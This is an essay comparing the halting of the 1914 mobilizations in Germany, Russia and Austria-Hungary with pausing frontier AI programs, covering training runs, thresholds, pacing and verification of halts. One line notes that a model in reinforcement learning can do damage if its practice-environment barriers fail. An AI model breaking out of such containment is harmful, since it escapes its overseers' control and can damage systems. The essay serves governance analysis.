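# Can a frontier AI program halt once committed? The question read through the mobilizations of 1914

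## What mobilization was, what a frontier AI program is, and what counts as halting

A frontier AI program consists of the people, chips, contracts, and training runs that a company or state uses to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training runs are the long computations that produce the models. Some companies with such programs have set their own thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or risk at which the program must stop or add safeguards. Whether a program can stop at such a point, with money and staff committed and rivals close behind, is an open question in AI governance.

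Scholars have long asked a similar question about the armies of 1914. In late July and early August, several European governments tried to hold back or redirect forces that were moving, or about to move, by railway timetable. In the best-remembered attempt, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to redirect an army bound for France to the east, and Moltke answered that it was impossible.

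American policymakers in a crisis tend to think first of the Munich Agreement of 1938. The historian Francis Gavin observes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that scholars of international relations are more likely to cite July 1914, which has shaped much of their thinking about wars that nobody quite intended. Gavin used the railways of 1914 to think about cyber weapons, but he warns that historians have challenged the older belief that strict adherence to mobilization schedules caused the war. The usefulness of the comparison therefore depends on how accurately it describes the role of the railways.

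### Calling up an army and moving it

The great continental armies of 1914 kept only part of their strength in uniform. The rest were reservists, trained men living as civilians. Mobilization meant calling them up, equipping them and bringing the army to war strength by a plan fixed in advance. Deployment was a separate step, in which trains carried the mobilized army to the frontier. German planners used separate trains for the two steps, with "mobilization transports" filling up the units and fortresses and "war transports" taking the finished formations to their assembly areas, according to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, part of an online history of the German army in 1914.

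The plan numbered its days from the first day of mobilization instead of using calendar dates, and the government named that first day when the time came. The Kaiser's order, which the collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI) reproduces, is dated 1 August 1914 and makes 2 August the first day. Everyone from corps commanders to stationmasters could then look up what they had to do on day three or day nine.

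*Railroads During Mobilization-5* describes how reservists began traveling to their units on the first two days of mobilization while much of the civilian timetable still ran. Civilian traffic stopped on the third day, and the mobilization transports peaked between the third and the fifth. The deployment trains began running on the evening of the fifth day and had carried most of the army by the fourteenth. An army corps, with its horses, guns and supply columns, filled about 140 trains and took a week to arrive at the usual rate of 20 trains a day.

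The General Staff prepared all this in yearly cycles that ran from 1 April to 31 March. For the first 20 days it scheduled 20,800 trains of 50 cars each, down to the minute, to move 2.07 million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies, according to *Mobilization-3-Planning*, from the same online history. The historian David Stevenson, cited in Ham's *War by train timetable*, puts the French total at 10,000 trains and the British at 1,000. The operations officer of each German corps had to copy the year's changes into the corps's own mobilization calendar himself, because the calendar was top secret.

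A change in one part disturbed the rest because every train needed a path, a slot on a given stretch of line at a given time. Trains could leave every 20 minutes on double track and every 40 on single track, where they also had to come back. The National Archives' *railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian Martin van Creveld as saying that eight trains a day on a single line was a record in 1870, and that the figure was 40 by 1914. A train sent somewhere new would take paths assigned to other trains, and some mobilization transports already had to cross the lines that the deployment trains were using.

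Arrangements along the route and at the destination were also hard to change. Officers had chosen villages for the troops to sleep in, at about ten houses to a company, and doctors had checked the wells. Stations along the way had food and coffee ready. To move an assembly area, the planners had to change the rail connections and sometimes build a new railhead with its own unloading ramps. Even speeding up the timetable took a long time. The railway department began recalculating it in the autumn of 1913 for an average speed of 40 kilometers an hour instead of 30, and the new version was still not ready in August 1914.

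The planners had deliberately chosen the low speed to leave slack for breakdowns and delays, but the system could not absorb improvised traffic on a large scale. British railwaymen had the same worry. *A fruitful collaboration*, a study of the British army's railway planning, quotes a prewar writer who argued that countless details had to be ready beforehand or a sudden rush of unplanned trains would clog the network.

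In Germany, fighting followed mobilization almost immediately. Six brigades left for the Belgian border before their reservists had joined them, because the plan required them to seize the fortress of Liège by the fourth day. A division had to take Luxembourg and its railways even sooner. Russia had more time between the order and the first battle. It needed a month or more to mobilize and concentrate its troops, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary, according to 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014). So halting a mobilization meant something different in Germany than in Russia.

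### From Sarajevo to the British declaration of war

Germany and Austria-Hungary were allies, as were France and Russia. Britain had an understanding with France and Russia but no firm commitment to fight. The dates below come mainly from the historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online) and the chronology in *July Crisis* (LibreTexts).

| Date (1914) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
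| 5 July | An Austro-Hungarian envoy reaches Berlin and obtains a promise of unconditional German support, the "blank cheque" |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that it has written to be unacceptable |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost all of them; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations; Russia decides on preparatory military measures, which begin the next day |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia; the Kaiser proposes that it halt in Belgrade, the Serbian capital |
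| 29–30 July | The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tries for the first time to restrain Austria-Hungary |
| 30 July | Tsar Nicholas II authorizes Russian general mobilization for the next day |
| 31 July | Russia mobilizes; Germany announces "imminent danger of war," and its first transports start moving |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia; Germany and France order general mobilization |
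| 2 August | First day of German mobilization; German troops enter Luxembourg; Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Berlin made all its attempts at restraint in the last week of the crisis, after Austria-Hungary had rejected Serbia's reply. Mombauer doubts that the machinery of mobilization mainly explains what followed. Europe had come through several crises in the preceding decade without a general war, and she argues that this one ended differently because "not everyone wanted to prevent a war." So when an attempt to halt fails, one question is how hard people tried.

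### How a company builds a frontier model

An AI company's equivalent of rolling stock is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialized chips housed by the thousand in data centers. The company uses some chips to train new models, some to run researchers' experiments, and others to run models for customers and its own staff.

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves a model by adjusting the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of data, much of it text. Researchers track progress with a measure called loss, which shows how well the raw model can compress the information in text. They can use it to forecast how strong the model will be when pretraining ends, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, a leading AI company, explains in *Measuring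 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing them well, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The tasks often involve using software tools, so a model can do damage at this stage if the barriers around its practice environment fail.

During a training run, engineers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. If a chip fails or somebody decides to stop, they can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. They can also abandon the run. OpenAI, another leading company, said it would do this and start a new run after an incident in September 2026, according to the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报).

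Developers set thresholds for testing by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. They then tie test results to decisions about development and release, as a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes. Astra, for example, is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, defines that level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching it obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. A threshold of this sort can set a condition for continuing, so crossing it does not by itself mean a halt.

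Companies also use their models internally, often before the public can. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. The last step is release. A company can switch off a model that customers reach through its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the numerical weights for anyone to download.

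### Four things called a pause

A halt is the stopping of something already begun or ordered, whether a troop movement, a training run or a release. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, with a date or a condition for resuming. In reports about AI companies the word covers at least four different acts:

- A company does not start a run it had planned. It gives up a future model, or delays it, and the chips are free for other work.
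- A company stops a run in progress. The checkpoint preserves the half-trained model, and the cost is mostly time.
- A company withholds a finished model or withdraws one from customers. The model still exists, and unless the company restricts internal use as well, its own staff can go on working with it and training the next one.
- A company slows its whole program without stopping it. Since July 2026 the companies have called this pacing.

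Pacing can slow a program while its data centers stay full. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) propose moving chips from research on new capabilities to serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. OpenAI uses the word more broadly in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where pacing includes joint action by the companies and intervention by governments.

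Real announcements mix these acts. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and carried on with smaller ones. OpenAI titled its announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) described the move as both a slowdown and a pause in the TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

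### Five questions to put to every case

Ham judges that stopping the trains of 1914 would have been technically possible but difficult, because the enemy's trains would be rolling too. A training run is physically easier to stop than a railway, since engineers can end the computation and keep the checkpoint. The main obstacles to halting a frontier AI program therefore lie elsewhere.

It is often clear on paper who had the authority to call a halt. The German mobilization order carries the names of the Kaiser and the chancellor. Yet according to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, the chancellor learned only on 1 August how little room the military plan left for diplomacy. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), gives the civilians more responsibility because they had explicitly approved the planning of operations and chose to defer to the soldiers.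 For an AI company, those who might hold this authority include the chief executive, the board and the government, but the formal right to stop a run is of little use to someone who does not know what the run is doing.

Moltke had dropped Germany's alternative plan, a large deployment to the east, in 1913. By contrast, the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, had a plan, Plan XVII, that let him move each corps's unloading point forwards, backwards or sideways, as Ham recounts. Both armies depended on railways, so the technology alone does not explain why one plan was less flexible than the other. In an AI program, having a second plan means knowing what the chips and the staff will do once training stops. Dean and Larsen's reallocation is one such plan.

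Stopping can lose a country or company its advantage over rivals. Germany meant to defeat France before Russia was ready, and each day's delay left it less time to do so. In AI, the equivalent is the leader's head start, measured by the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current position. A company three months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be in front, but a company ten days ahead would lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too.

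Even if a program halted, its rivals might not be able to see that it had. In 1914 France pulled its troops back ten kilometers from the border, an act of restraint that was easy to see. It wanted to avoid accidental clashes and to give Britain no reason to think France responsible for starting the war. Pausing a training run involves no such visible withdrawal. Anthropic concedes that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI labs, and a rival that cannot see a halt has little reason to match it. Verification is meant to let one party check that another has stopped. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job their chips perform. They accept that the basic version of their scheme would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

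## Germany, 1 August 1914: the order to turn the army east

Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the German mobilization order at five in the afternoon of Saturday, 1 August 1914. In the text reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, he ordered the army and navy to make ready for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and named no enemy. He did not need to, because the General Staff had only one plan for deploying the army, under which seven armies would go west against France while a weak force held the border with Russia. Over the next six hours the Kaiser tried to send the whole army east instead, halted one division before it entered Luxembourg, and then let the original plan go ahead.

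### The evening at the palace

Moltke was on his way back to the General Staff when he was told to return to the palace at once. The best-known account of what followed is his own, in his *Erinnerungen* (1922), a volume of his papers. He wrote it in November 1914, ill and without notes, just after losing his command, and he warned that it might contain errors. He meant it only for his wife, Eliza, who published it after his death to defend him against the charge of incompetence and because she thought it proved that the German government had not wanted the war.

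Moltke found the Kaiser, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, the war minister and several others in a joyful mood. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had telegraphed that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering to keep France out of the war if Germany took no hostile action against it. Germany would then have only Russia to fight. "So we simply deploy the whole army in the east," the Kaiser told him.

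Moltke answered that turning the army east was impossible. He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, because it took a full year of hard work and could not be changed once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food. Moltke also made the strategic objection that marching the whole German army into Russia would leave it with a mobilizing France at its back. He did not see how Britain could restrain the French, even with the best will in the world.

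The Kaiser grew angry. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," he said, meaning Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria and France. The younger Moltke wrote that the remark hurt because he had never claimed to be his uncle's equal.

Eventually Moltke talked the Kaiser into a compromise. The army would complete its western deployment, and Moltke could then move forces of any size to the east. In their reply to London, the Germans welcomed the offer but said that, for technical reasons, the deployment had to go ahead on the French border as well. They promised to leave France alone if it kept quiet under British supervision, and not to cross the French border before seven in the evening on Monday, 3 August. Barbara Tuchman points out in *The Guns of August* (1962; passage reprinted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare)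 that the promise about the border required no change of plan, since the General Staff had scheduled no crossing before then.

The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, then objected to the occupation of Luxembourg. Under the plan, the 16th Division, based at Trier, would occupy the neutral grand duchy on the first day of mobilization. Moltke needed Luxembourg's railways for the deployment and feared that the French might seize them first. Bethmann Hollweg said the occupation must not happen under any circumstances, because it would threaten France directly and make the British guarantee worthless. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told his aide-de-camp to stop the division. Moltke protested that he could not do without the railways, and the Kaiser told him to use others.

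Moltke went home and wept. When his staff gave him the written confirmation of the order, he slammed down his pen and refused to sign. He said he would not put his first signature of the war on an order that revoked a prepared measure and that the troops would take as a sign of uncertainty. He told a subordinate to do what he liked with it, then sat in his room doing nothing until eleven o'clock.

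In London, Ambassador Lichnowsky saw Grey at half past three (half past four in Berlin) and came out expecting the worst. Wilson (1994), in *Understanding the ‘misunderstanding’ of 1 August 1914*, quotes the diary of a newspaper editor who met Lichnowsky in St James's Park and heard from him that Britain would probably side with the French. At about this time, Lichnowsky's earlier, hopeful telegram was causing joy in Berlin. He withdrew it the same day, but telegrams took hours to arrive. A telegram explaining that Britain had made no definite proposal at all reached the German foreign ministry only after eleven at night. At about the same hour, Bethmann Hollweg was still telling his ambassadors in Vienna and Rome that Britain might stay neutral.

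The Kaiser had gone to bed and got up again by the time Moltke returned. He received Moltke in his bedroom with a coat over his nightclothes and handed him a telegram from King George V, who thought there must have been "some misunderstanding" about a suggestion in a friendly talk between Grey and Lichnowsky. "Now you can do what you like," the Kaiser said. Moltke telegraphed the 16th Division to enter Luxembourg. To give the troops some reason for the reversal, he added that news of French mobilization had just come in, although he had used the same news to argue against the Kaiser hours before.

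Some of the troops had already crossed into Luxembourg. Paul Eyschen, the head of Luxembourg's government, had telegraphed Berlin after nine that evening to report that Prussian officers and men had occupied the station at Ulflingen, in the north of the country, and torn up track beyond it. He understood that they came from the 69th Regiment at Trier. He wrote that he could only assume a mistake and that he expected an apology. According to Weapons and Warfare, the division's hurriedly readied units had instructions to leave as soon as they reported themselves fit to march, which may explain why one party went early. *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) recounts that advance parties of the 29th and 69th regiments crossed during the night by bicycle, car and train, and met no resistance.

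### Why mobilization ran straight into an attack

The plan went back to Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, who set it out in a memorandum of December 1905. He expected Germany to fight France and Russia at the same time, and geography seemed to allow a quick victory only against France. The German armies would go around the French border fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilizing, and then turn on Russia. When Schlieffen wrote, defeat by Japan and revolution at home had crippled the Russian army. Nobody worked out the eastern half of his plan in detail, as Stein notes in 1914-1918-online.

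Moltke kept the idea but changed the route to bypass the Netherlands, partly to avoid making another enemy and partly so that a blockaded Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbor. His right wing now had to squeeze between Aachen and the Dutch border, and the Belgian fortress of Liège, which covered the main roads and railways, stood in the way. Above all, he wanted the railway line from Aachen to Liège undamaged, so he decided to seize the city by surprise before the rest of his army arrived.

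The General Staff developed this attack in 1911 and kept it secret even from the Kaiser, whom the officers considered a gossip, according to *August 3, 1914*, a page from the online history of the German army that also describes its railway planning. The commanders who had to carry it out would learn the details as they went along. They faced some 41,500 Belgian regulars, garrison troops, reservists and militia, and Moltke called the attack a gamble. He set it for 5 August, the fourth day of mobilization. He therefore had to start fighting in a neutral country some ten days before his own army was in place, whereas a general with an ordinary plan could complete his deployment and then wait for orders.

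The General Staff had updated its alternative plan, for a large deployment against Russia, every year until Moltke dropped it in 1913. This in effect made it impossible for Germany to fight Russia without attacking France first. Moltke had never believed that the situation the plan was meant for would arise. Some years earlier, when the foreign ministry suggested that France might stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia, he replied that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was doubtful, Germany would have to declare war on France at once. On 1 August the Kaiser asked for an eastern war that his chief of staff had already considered and ruled out.

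### What was impossible, and what was not

Moltke applied the word "impossible" to turning the army east, not to stopping it at the border or completing the western deployment without attacking.

The Kaiser did stop the one division that was about to cross into Luxembourg. His aide passed on the order, and apart from the party at Ulflingen the division seems to have stayed out until Moltke released it late that night. Moltke objected that the French might take the undefended railways, but the Kaiser was entitled to run that military risk. The halt ended because the reason for it had disappeared. The Kaiser held back the first scheduled move of the campaign with a single instruction, whatever the merits of A. J. P. Taylor's thesis that railway timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen.

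Turning the army round was far harder. Moltke's most important critic on this point was General Hermann von Staabs (often spelled Staab in English), who had run the railway department of the General Staff. Tuchman writes that Moltke's published memoir so incensed Staabs that he wrote a book, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* (1925), to prove that the army could have been turned. By her summary, he showed with charts and graphs that, given notice on 1 August, he could have had four of the seven western armies on the eastern front by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west.

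Staabs's book is weaker evidence than Tuchman suggests. According to a reader whose notes Weapons and Warfare also reproduces, the first 41 of its 85 pages cover the history of German war planning since 1871. Only one chapter, of about 25 pages, deals with whether the plan could have changed at the outbreak of war. Staabs argued there in general terms, without the details of the old eastern plan. He was defending his department's reputation, much as Eliza von Moltke was defending her husband's, and he mostly wanted to show that nobody should blame the railway section for the attack on France.

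Moltke and Staabs were also assessing different plans. Moltke rejected the Kaiser's demand to send the whole army east. Staabs proposed moving four armies and leaving three in the west, which would have partly addressed Moltke's fear of an unguarded rear.

The dates partly support Staabs. On the evening of 1 August, the first day of mobilization had not yet begun. Reservists would spend the next few days traveling to their own units, whichever enemy they were going to fight, and the main deployment trains would not start running until the evening of 6 August. Apart from the troops meant for Luxembourg and Liège and those guarding the borders, there were hardly any troops on trains to turn round. The difficulty was to produce a new timetable in five days. Railway officers did practice improvising, and Tuchman writes that in their yearly exercises they had to divert traffic when telegrams reported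 cut lines and destroyed bridges.

But diverting traffic round a broken bridge is a much smaller job than reversing a deployment. The same department had spent most of a year recalculating the timetable for faster trains and had not finished. The last eastern plan was about a year out of date, and the army had grown considerably under the laws of 1912 and 1913, so the old schedules would no longer have fitted the units. Probably no one could have arranged a complete reversal that night. A partial reversal may have been possible, though it would have taken two weeks and caused considerable confusion, and Staabs does not seem to have proved that it could be done.

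Tuchman also cites Matthias Erzberger, a leading Catholic politician. He claimed that Moltke admitted to him within six months that attacking France first had been a mistake and that most of the army should have gone east. Even if Erzberger reported him correctly, Moltke's later regret has little bearing on what the railways could have done on 1 August.

Moltke himself proposed completing the western deployment without attacking. By his own account, the army could travel to the French border, get off its trains and wait, and he could afterwards send as much of it east as the Kaiser wished. But the promise to London covered only the French border and ran out on Monday evening, and the attack on Liège was due on Wednesday. If the British offer had been real, the Kaiser would have had to order a second halt within four days, this time to an operation that he may not have known about and on which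 the whole western advance depended. On 5 August, when the first reports from Liège were bad, the Kaiser told Moltke that the move against Belgium had brought the war with Britain down on him.

An AI company at a threshold can similarly hold back a finished model, move its chips and staff to other work, or complete a training run and leave the result unused. The German case suggests that holding back is the easiest to order at short notice, and that redirection needs a second plan that somebody has kept current. Completing the run and then waiting is safe only if no step before the wait is irreversible.

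### Who could order a halt, and who would have noticed

The Kaiser's authority was clear. *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (Hamilton and Herwig, 2004) explains that the German constitution gave him alone the power to declare war, subject to the approval of the upper house. Moltke's refusal to sign changed nothing, because the order had already gone out by telephone.

The Kaiser lacked a way to check what Moltke told him about the railways. Moltke does not mention anyone suggesting that they ask the railway department, whose former chief later wrote that redirecting the army was feasible. Hamilton and Herwig argue that when a handful of people decide on war, misinformation, weak nerves and bad timing can easily change the outcome. On timing, Moltke was convinced that the Kaiser would never have signed the mobilization order if Lichnowsky's telegram had come half an hour sooner.

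Moltke was also not a neutral adviser. In December 1912 he had said of a future war, "the sooner, the better." The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any prospect of winning. In a memorandum that reached the chancellor a few days before the war, reproduced as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he treated a two-front war as almost unavoidable and warned that Germany's position was worsening daily as its neighbors prepared. Even in his memoir he held that the highest art of diplomacy was to let the state enter a war on favorable terms, rather than to keep the peace at any price. With these opinions, he had little reason to look for a way to turn the army around. He may still have been right about the trains, but the Kaiser had no way to separate his technical judgment from his wish for war.

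The damage from stopping depended on how long the stop lasted. A few hours' delay at the Luxembourg border had no visible effect on the campaign. A move to the east, or a long wait in the west, would have been more damaging, because Moltke's plan relied on taking Liège by surprise and beating France before Russia, whose general mobilization had begun on 31 July, could fight at full strength. He would have had to give up both advantages on the basis of a British promise about French behavior.

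Neither side could have told whether the other was holding back. From across the border, a German army that had deployed and meant to wait would have looked the same as one about to attack. Moltke had the same worry about the French, and he asked that they temporarily hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee. The others in the room rejected this as a vote of no confidence in Britain. Eyschen could not have known about the argument in the palace, and saw only soldiers tearing up his railway on the evening the Kaiser had ordered them to stay out of Luxembourg.

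## Russia and Austria-Hungary, July and August 1914: a cancelled order and an army sent the wrong way

On 29 July 1914, three days before the scene in the Berlin palace, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia stopped a general mobilization by telephone. The telegrams calling up his whole army were ready in the St. Petersburg telegraph office at half past nine that evening when the order came to hold them. They went out just after six the next evening. That same week, Austria-Hungary sent a large part of its army toward Serbia, found that it needed those troops against Russia, and let them finish the journey anyway.

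### Partial mobilization and the measures before it

On 24 July, the Russian ministers agreed in principle to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The minutes in the World War I Document Archive's *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914) show that they asked the Tsar to agree to mobilize four military districts (Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan) and the fleets "according to the progress of events," without saying which events. They left out the Warsaw district, which bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, because they hoped to pressure Vienna without alarming Berlin. They also advised the Serbs, if they could not defend themselves, to let the Austrians in and rely on the great powers. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a scholarly forum on the origins of the war, reports that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, considered this advice an "abdication."

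On 26 July the army began the measures that Russian regulations prescribed for a "period preparatory to war." According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable, then an emergency cabinet meeting had to examine their decision and the Tsar had to confirm it. These requirements were strict on paper, but in July 1914 the ministers decided to begin the period while they were still trying to get Serbia more time to answer the ultimatum.

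Historians disagree about how provocative the measures were. Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, takes the attempt at secrecy as a sign that the Russians knew the measures were dangerous. Konstantin Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as Provocation?"), cites the historians Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, who found no orders or rail movements sending units toward the border on 24 and 25 July. But that evidence covers only the two days when the government made its decisions, and German intelligence soon noticed the preparations that followed.

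### The cancelled telegrams

Historians' accounts of the next few days rely heavily on General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the mobilization section of the Russian General Staff. Frantz summarized Dobrorolsky's account for German readers in *Die russische Mobilmachung*. Frantz worked at the German national archive soon after the war and wanted to show that Russia had caused it, but his account of the cancellation follows Dobrorolsky, a Russian officer who was there.

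Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. That evening the Russian General Staff prepared orders for both partial and general mobilization for the Tsar to sign. The next morning Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the General Staff, gave Dobrorolsky the signed order for general mobilization, with 30 July as its first day. The order still needed the signatures of three ministers, and collecting them took most of the day. Tarasov recounts that Dobrorolsky found the interior minister praying in his office. The navy minister was astonished and said that the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany.

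Dobrorolsky took the telegram to the telegraph office himself. Everything was ready when Yanushkevich telephoned to say that the Tsar wanted partial mobilization instead. A message from the Tsar's cousin, the Kaiser, had revived his hopes of a settlement. The partial order went out at about midnight. Dobrorolsky went back to Yanushkevich's office, openly annoyed, and learned that the Tsar was taking full responsibility.

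The order was easy to stop while it was still in one building, but word of it had already spread. During the day Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization. Frantz assumes the other districts received the same notice, and suspects this was why a corps commander at Grodno mobilized his troops too early. A foreign ministry official was still telling the French ambassador at eleven that night, an hour and a half after the cancellation, that general mobilization would begin in secret.

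The Germans could not see that the Tsar had held anything back. The Russian ambassador had told them that Russia was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, and they had reports of preparations elsewhere. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, had falsely assured the German ambassador that same day that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. During the night the Tsar, meaning to reassure the Kaiser, telegraphed him that he had decided on his military measures five days earlier, in defense against Austria. The Kaiser concluded that Russia had been preparing for war while asking him to mediate.

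But Berlin changed course that same night. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that Russia was bluffing until he learned of the partial mobilization. At three in the morning he telegraphed Vienna that "we must decline to let ourselves be dragged by Vienna" into a world war. For most of 30 July, the Tsar held back his general mobilization while Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Austria-Hungary, and neither could count on the other's restraint.

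### Would partial mobilization have wrecked the general one?

Dobrorolsky had warned Yanushkevich on 24 July that the General Staff had no plan for a war against Austria-Hungary alone. Its schedule had two variants, one in case Germany sent its main forces against France and the other in case it sent them against Russia. Both placed armies on the German and Austrian borders at once and differed mainly in where the Fourth Army would go.

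The staff would have had to improvise to mobilize only four districts. Many units from Moscow and Kazan were due to assemble inside the Warsaw district, which would still be on a peace footing. Moscow and Kazan also had most of the reservists for regiments stationed in other districts. With Warsaw left out, Russia would have no mobilized troops along the northern border of Galicia, the Austrian province next to Russian Poland. If a general mobilization became necessary a few days later, the railways would have to start with men and rolling stock in places their timetable did not allow for.

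In *Russian mobilization*, an extract from his memoirs, the French ambassador Maurice Paléologue recalls asking on the night of 29 July whether Russia could make do with a partial mobilization for the time being. He was told that this would dislocate "the entire machinery of general mobilization" and leave Russia defenseless in Poland and opposite East Prussia if Germany joined in.

The American historian Sean McMeekin goes further and calls the partial mobilization technically impossible, a diplomatic trick to keep France and Britain on Russia's side. But Tarasov points out that General Dobrorolsky admitted in his later memoirs that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay. The disaster he feared would have come only if a general mobilization had to follow.

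These events are a poor test of how much a partial mobilization would have disrupted a general one. The partial order had been out for only about 18 hours when the general one replaced it, so hardly any reservists can have traveled far. The Russian armies were still able to invade East Prussia in mid-August, but a week of partial mobilization might have caused much more confusion. The generals seem to have been right that there was a problem. How serious it was depended on whether Germany was going to fight, and Frantz objects that Dobrorolsky assumed it would without ever giving his reasons.

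The problem was also temporary. The General Staff planned to improve the system by the end of 1914 so that each district could mobilize by itself. If the crisis had come five months later, the Tsar might have had the alternative he wanted.

### The second order

On 30 July the war minister and Yanushkevich telephoned the Tsar to tell him that partial mobilization was a mistake, but he refused to reverse his decision, according to a day-by-day account of the crisis (Oxford University Press, 2014). Yanushkevich then lobbied Sazonov and gave him a political argument to take to the Tsar. If Russia got stuck with a partial mobilization, the Kaiser could extract a promise of neutrality from France and then attack while Russia was unready.

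Sazonov saw the Tsar at three in the afternoon. He described the audience years later in a French review, and a New Zealand newspaper summarized his article in 1927 under the title *Tsar and the War*. The Tsar looked tired and anxious. That morning the Kaiser had warned him by telegram that he could not go on mediating if Russia kept mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, and the tone had offended the Tsar. He said the Kaiser seemed to have forgotten that Austria had mobilized first. If Russia stopped now, he said, it would be disarmed against Austria, and "that would be madness." Sazonov told him that his conscience was clear. After a long silence the Tsar said that Sazonov was right and told him to pass on the order.

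Sazonov wrote this account to defend himself, so he naturally has the Tsar reach the decision with little prompting. But the argument about Austria is useful here because the Tsar had stopped the general mobilization without getting anything in return, and the Kaiser was now demanding that he stop the partial one too. An AI company that pauses alone could be in the same position if its rivals keep training and treat the pause as a starting point for further demands.

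Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich and told him to give his orders and then disappear for the rest of the day. The blog post *July 30th 1914* (2014) repeats another version, in which Sazonov told Yanushkevich he could now smash his telephone, as Yanushkevich had said he would if he received the order a second time. Dobrorolsky puts the call at about one o'clock, which cannot be right if the audience began at three. In every version, the two men wanted to keep Yanushkevich out of the Tsar's reach until the telegrams had gone.

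Before six o'clock, one call to the telegraph office could still have stopped Russia's mobilization, as it had the night before. Within a few hours the order had reached every district and reservists were reporting to their depots, so a halt would have required a second order to the whole empire.

The Tsar's authority was not in doubt on either day. Hamilton and Herwig name him and the Kaiser as the two monarchs who said no to war during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them otherwise. One of the Tsar's advisers, the war minister Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings while trying to let Sazonov know through private channels how weak the army was. Dobrorolsky later remarked that Russia could have avoided war in 1914 with different men in charge of its army.

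Russia also had less time to spare than Germany, because its army was slower to mobilize and each day's pause delayed it further. According to 1914-1918-online, the Russian General Staff estimated in 1913 that mobilization would take 13 to 15 days, and 40 for troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan, against 12 days for the Germans. But the Russian plan, unlike the German one, did not require an attack on a neutral country in the first week, so Russia could mobilize and then wait.

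On 31 July the Tsar wrote to the Kaiser that it was "technically impossible" to stop Russia's preparations, although he had stopped them himself two days before. He promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria continued. Germany replied by demanding that Russia suspend its military measures by midday on 1 August, as Sazonov (1914), in *The July Crisis*, recorded the next day. Whether the Russian leaders had known all along that mobilization would mean war is still disputed.

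Even a real halt would have been hard to believe by then. On 30 July France had urged Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them anyway.

### Halt in Belgrade

The Kaiser had suggested a stopping point for the Austro-Hungarian army on 28 July, after he read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and decided that it left no reason for war. He wrote that Austria-Hungary should occupy Belgrade, hold it as a pledge until Serbia kept its promises, and negotiate from there. Grey independently made a similar proposal the next day. He told the German ambassador that he could obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Vienna if it accepted mediation, and that Serbia would be punished with Russia's consent.

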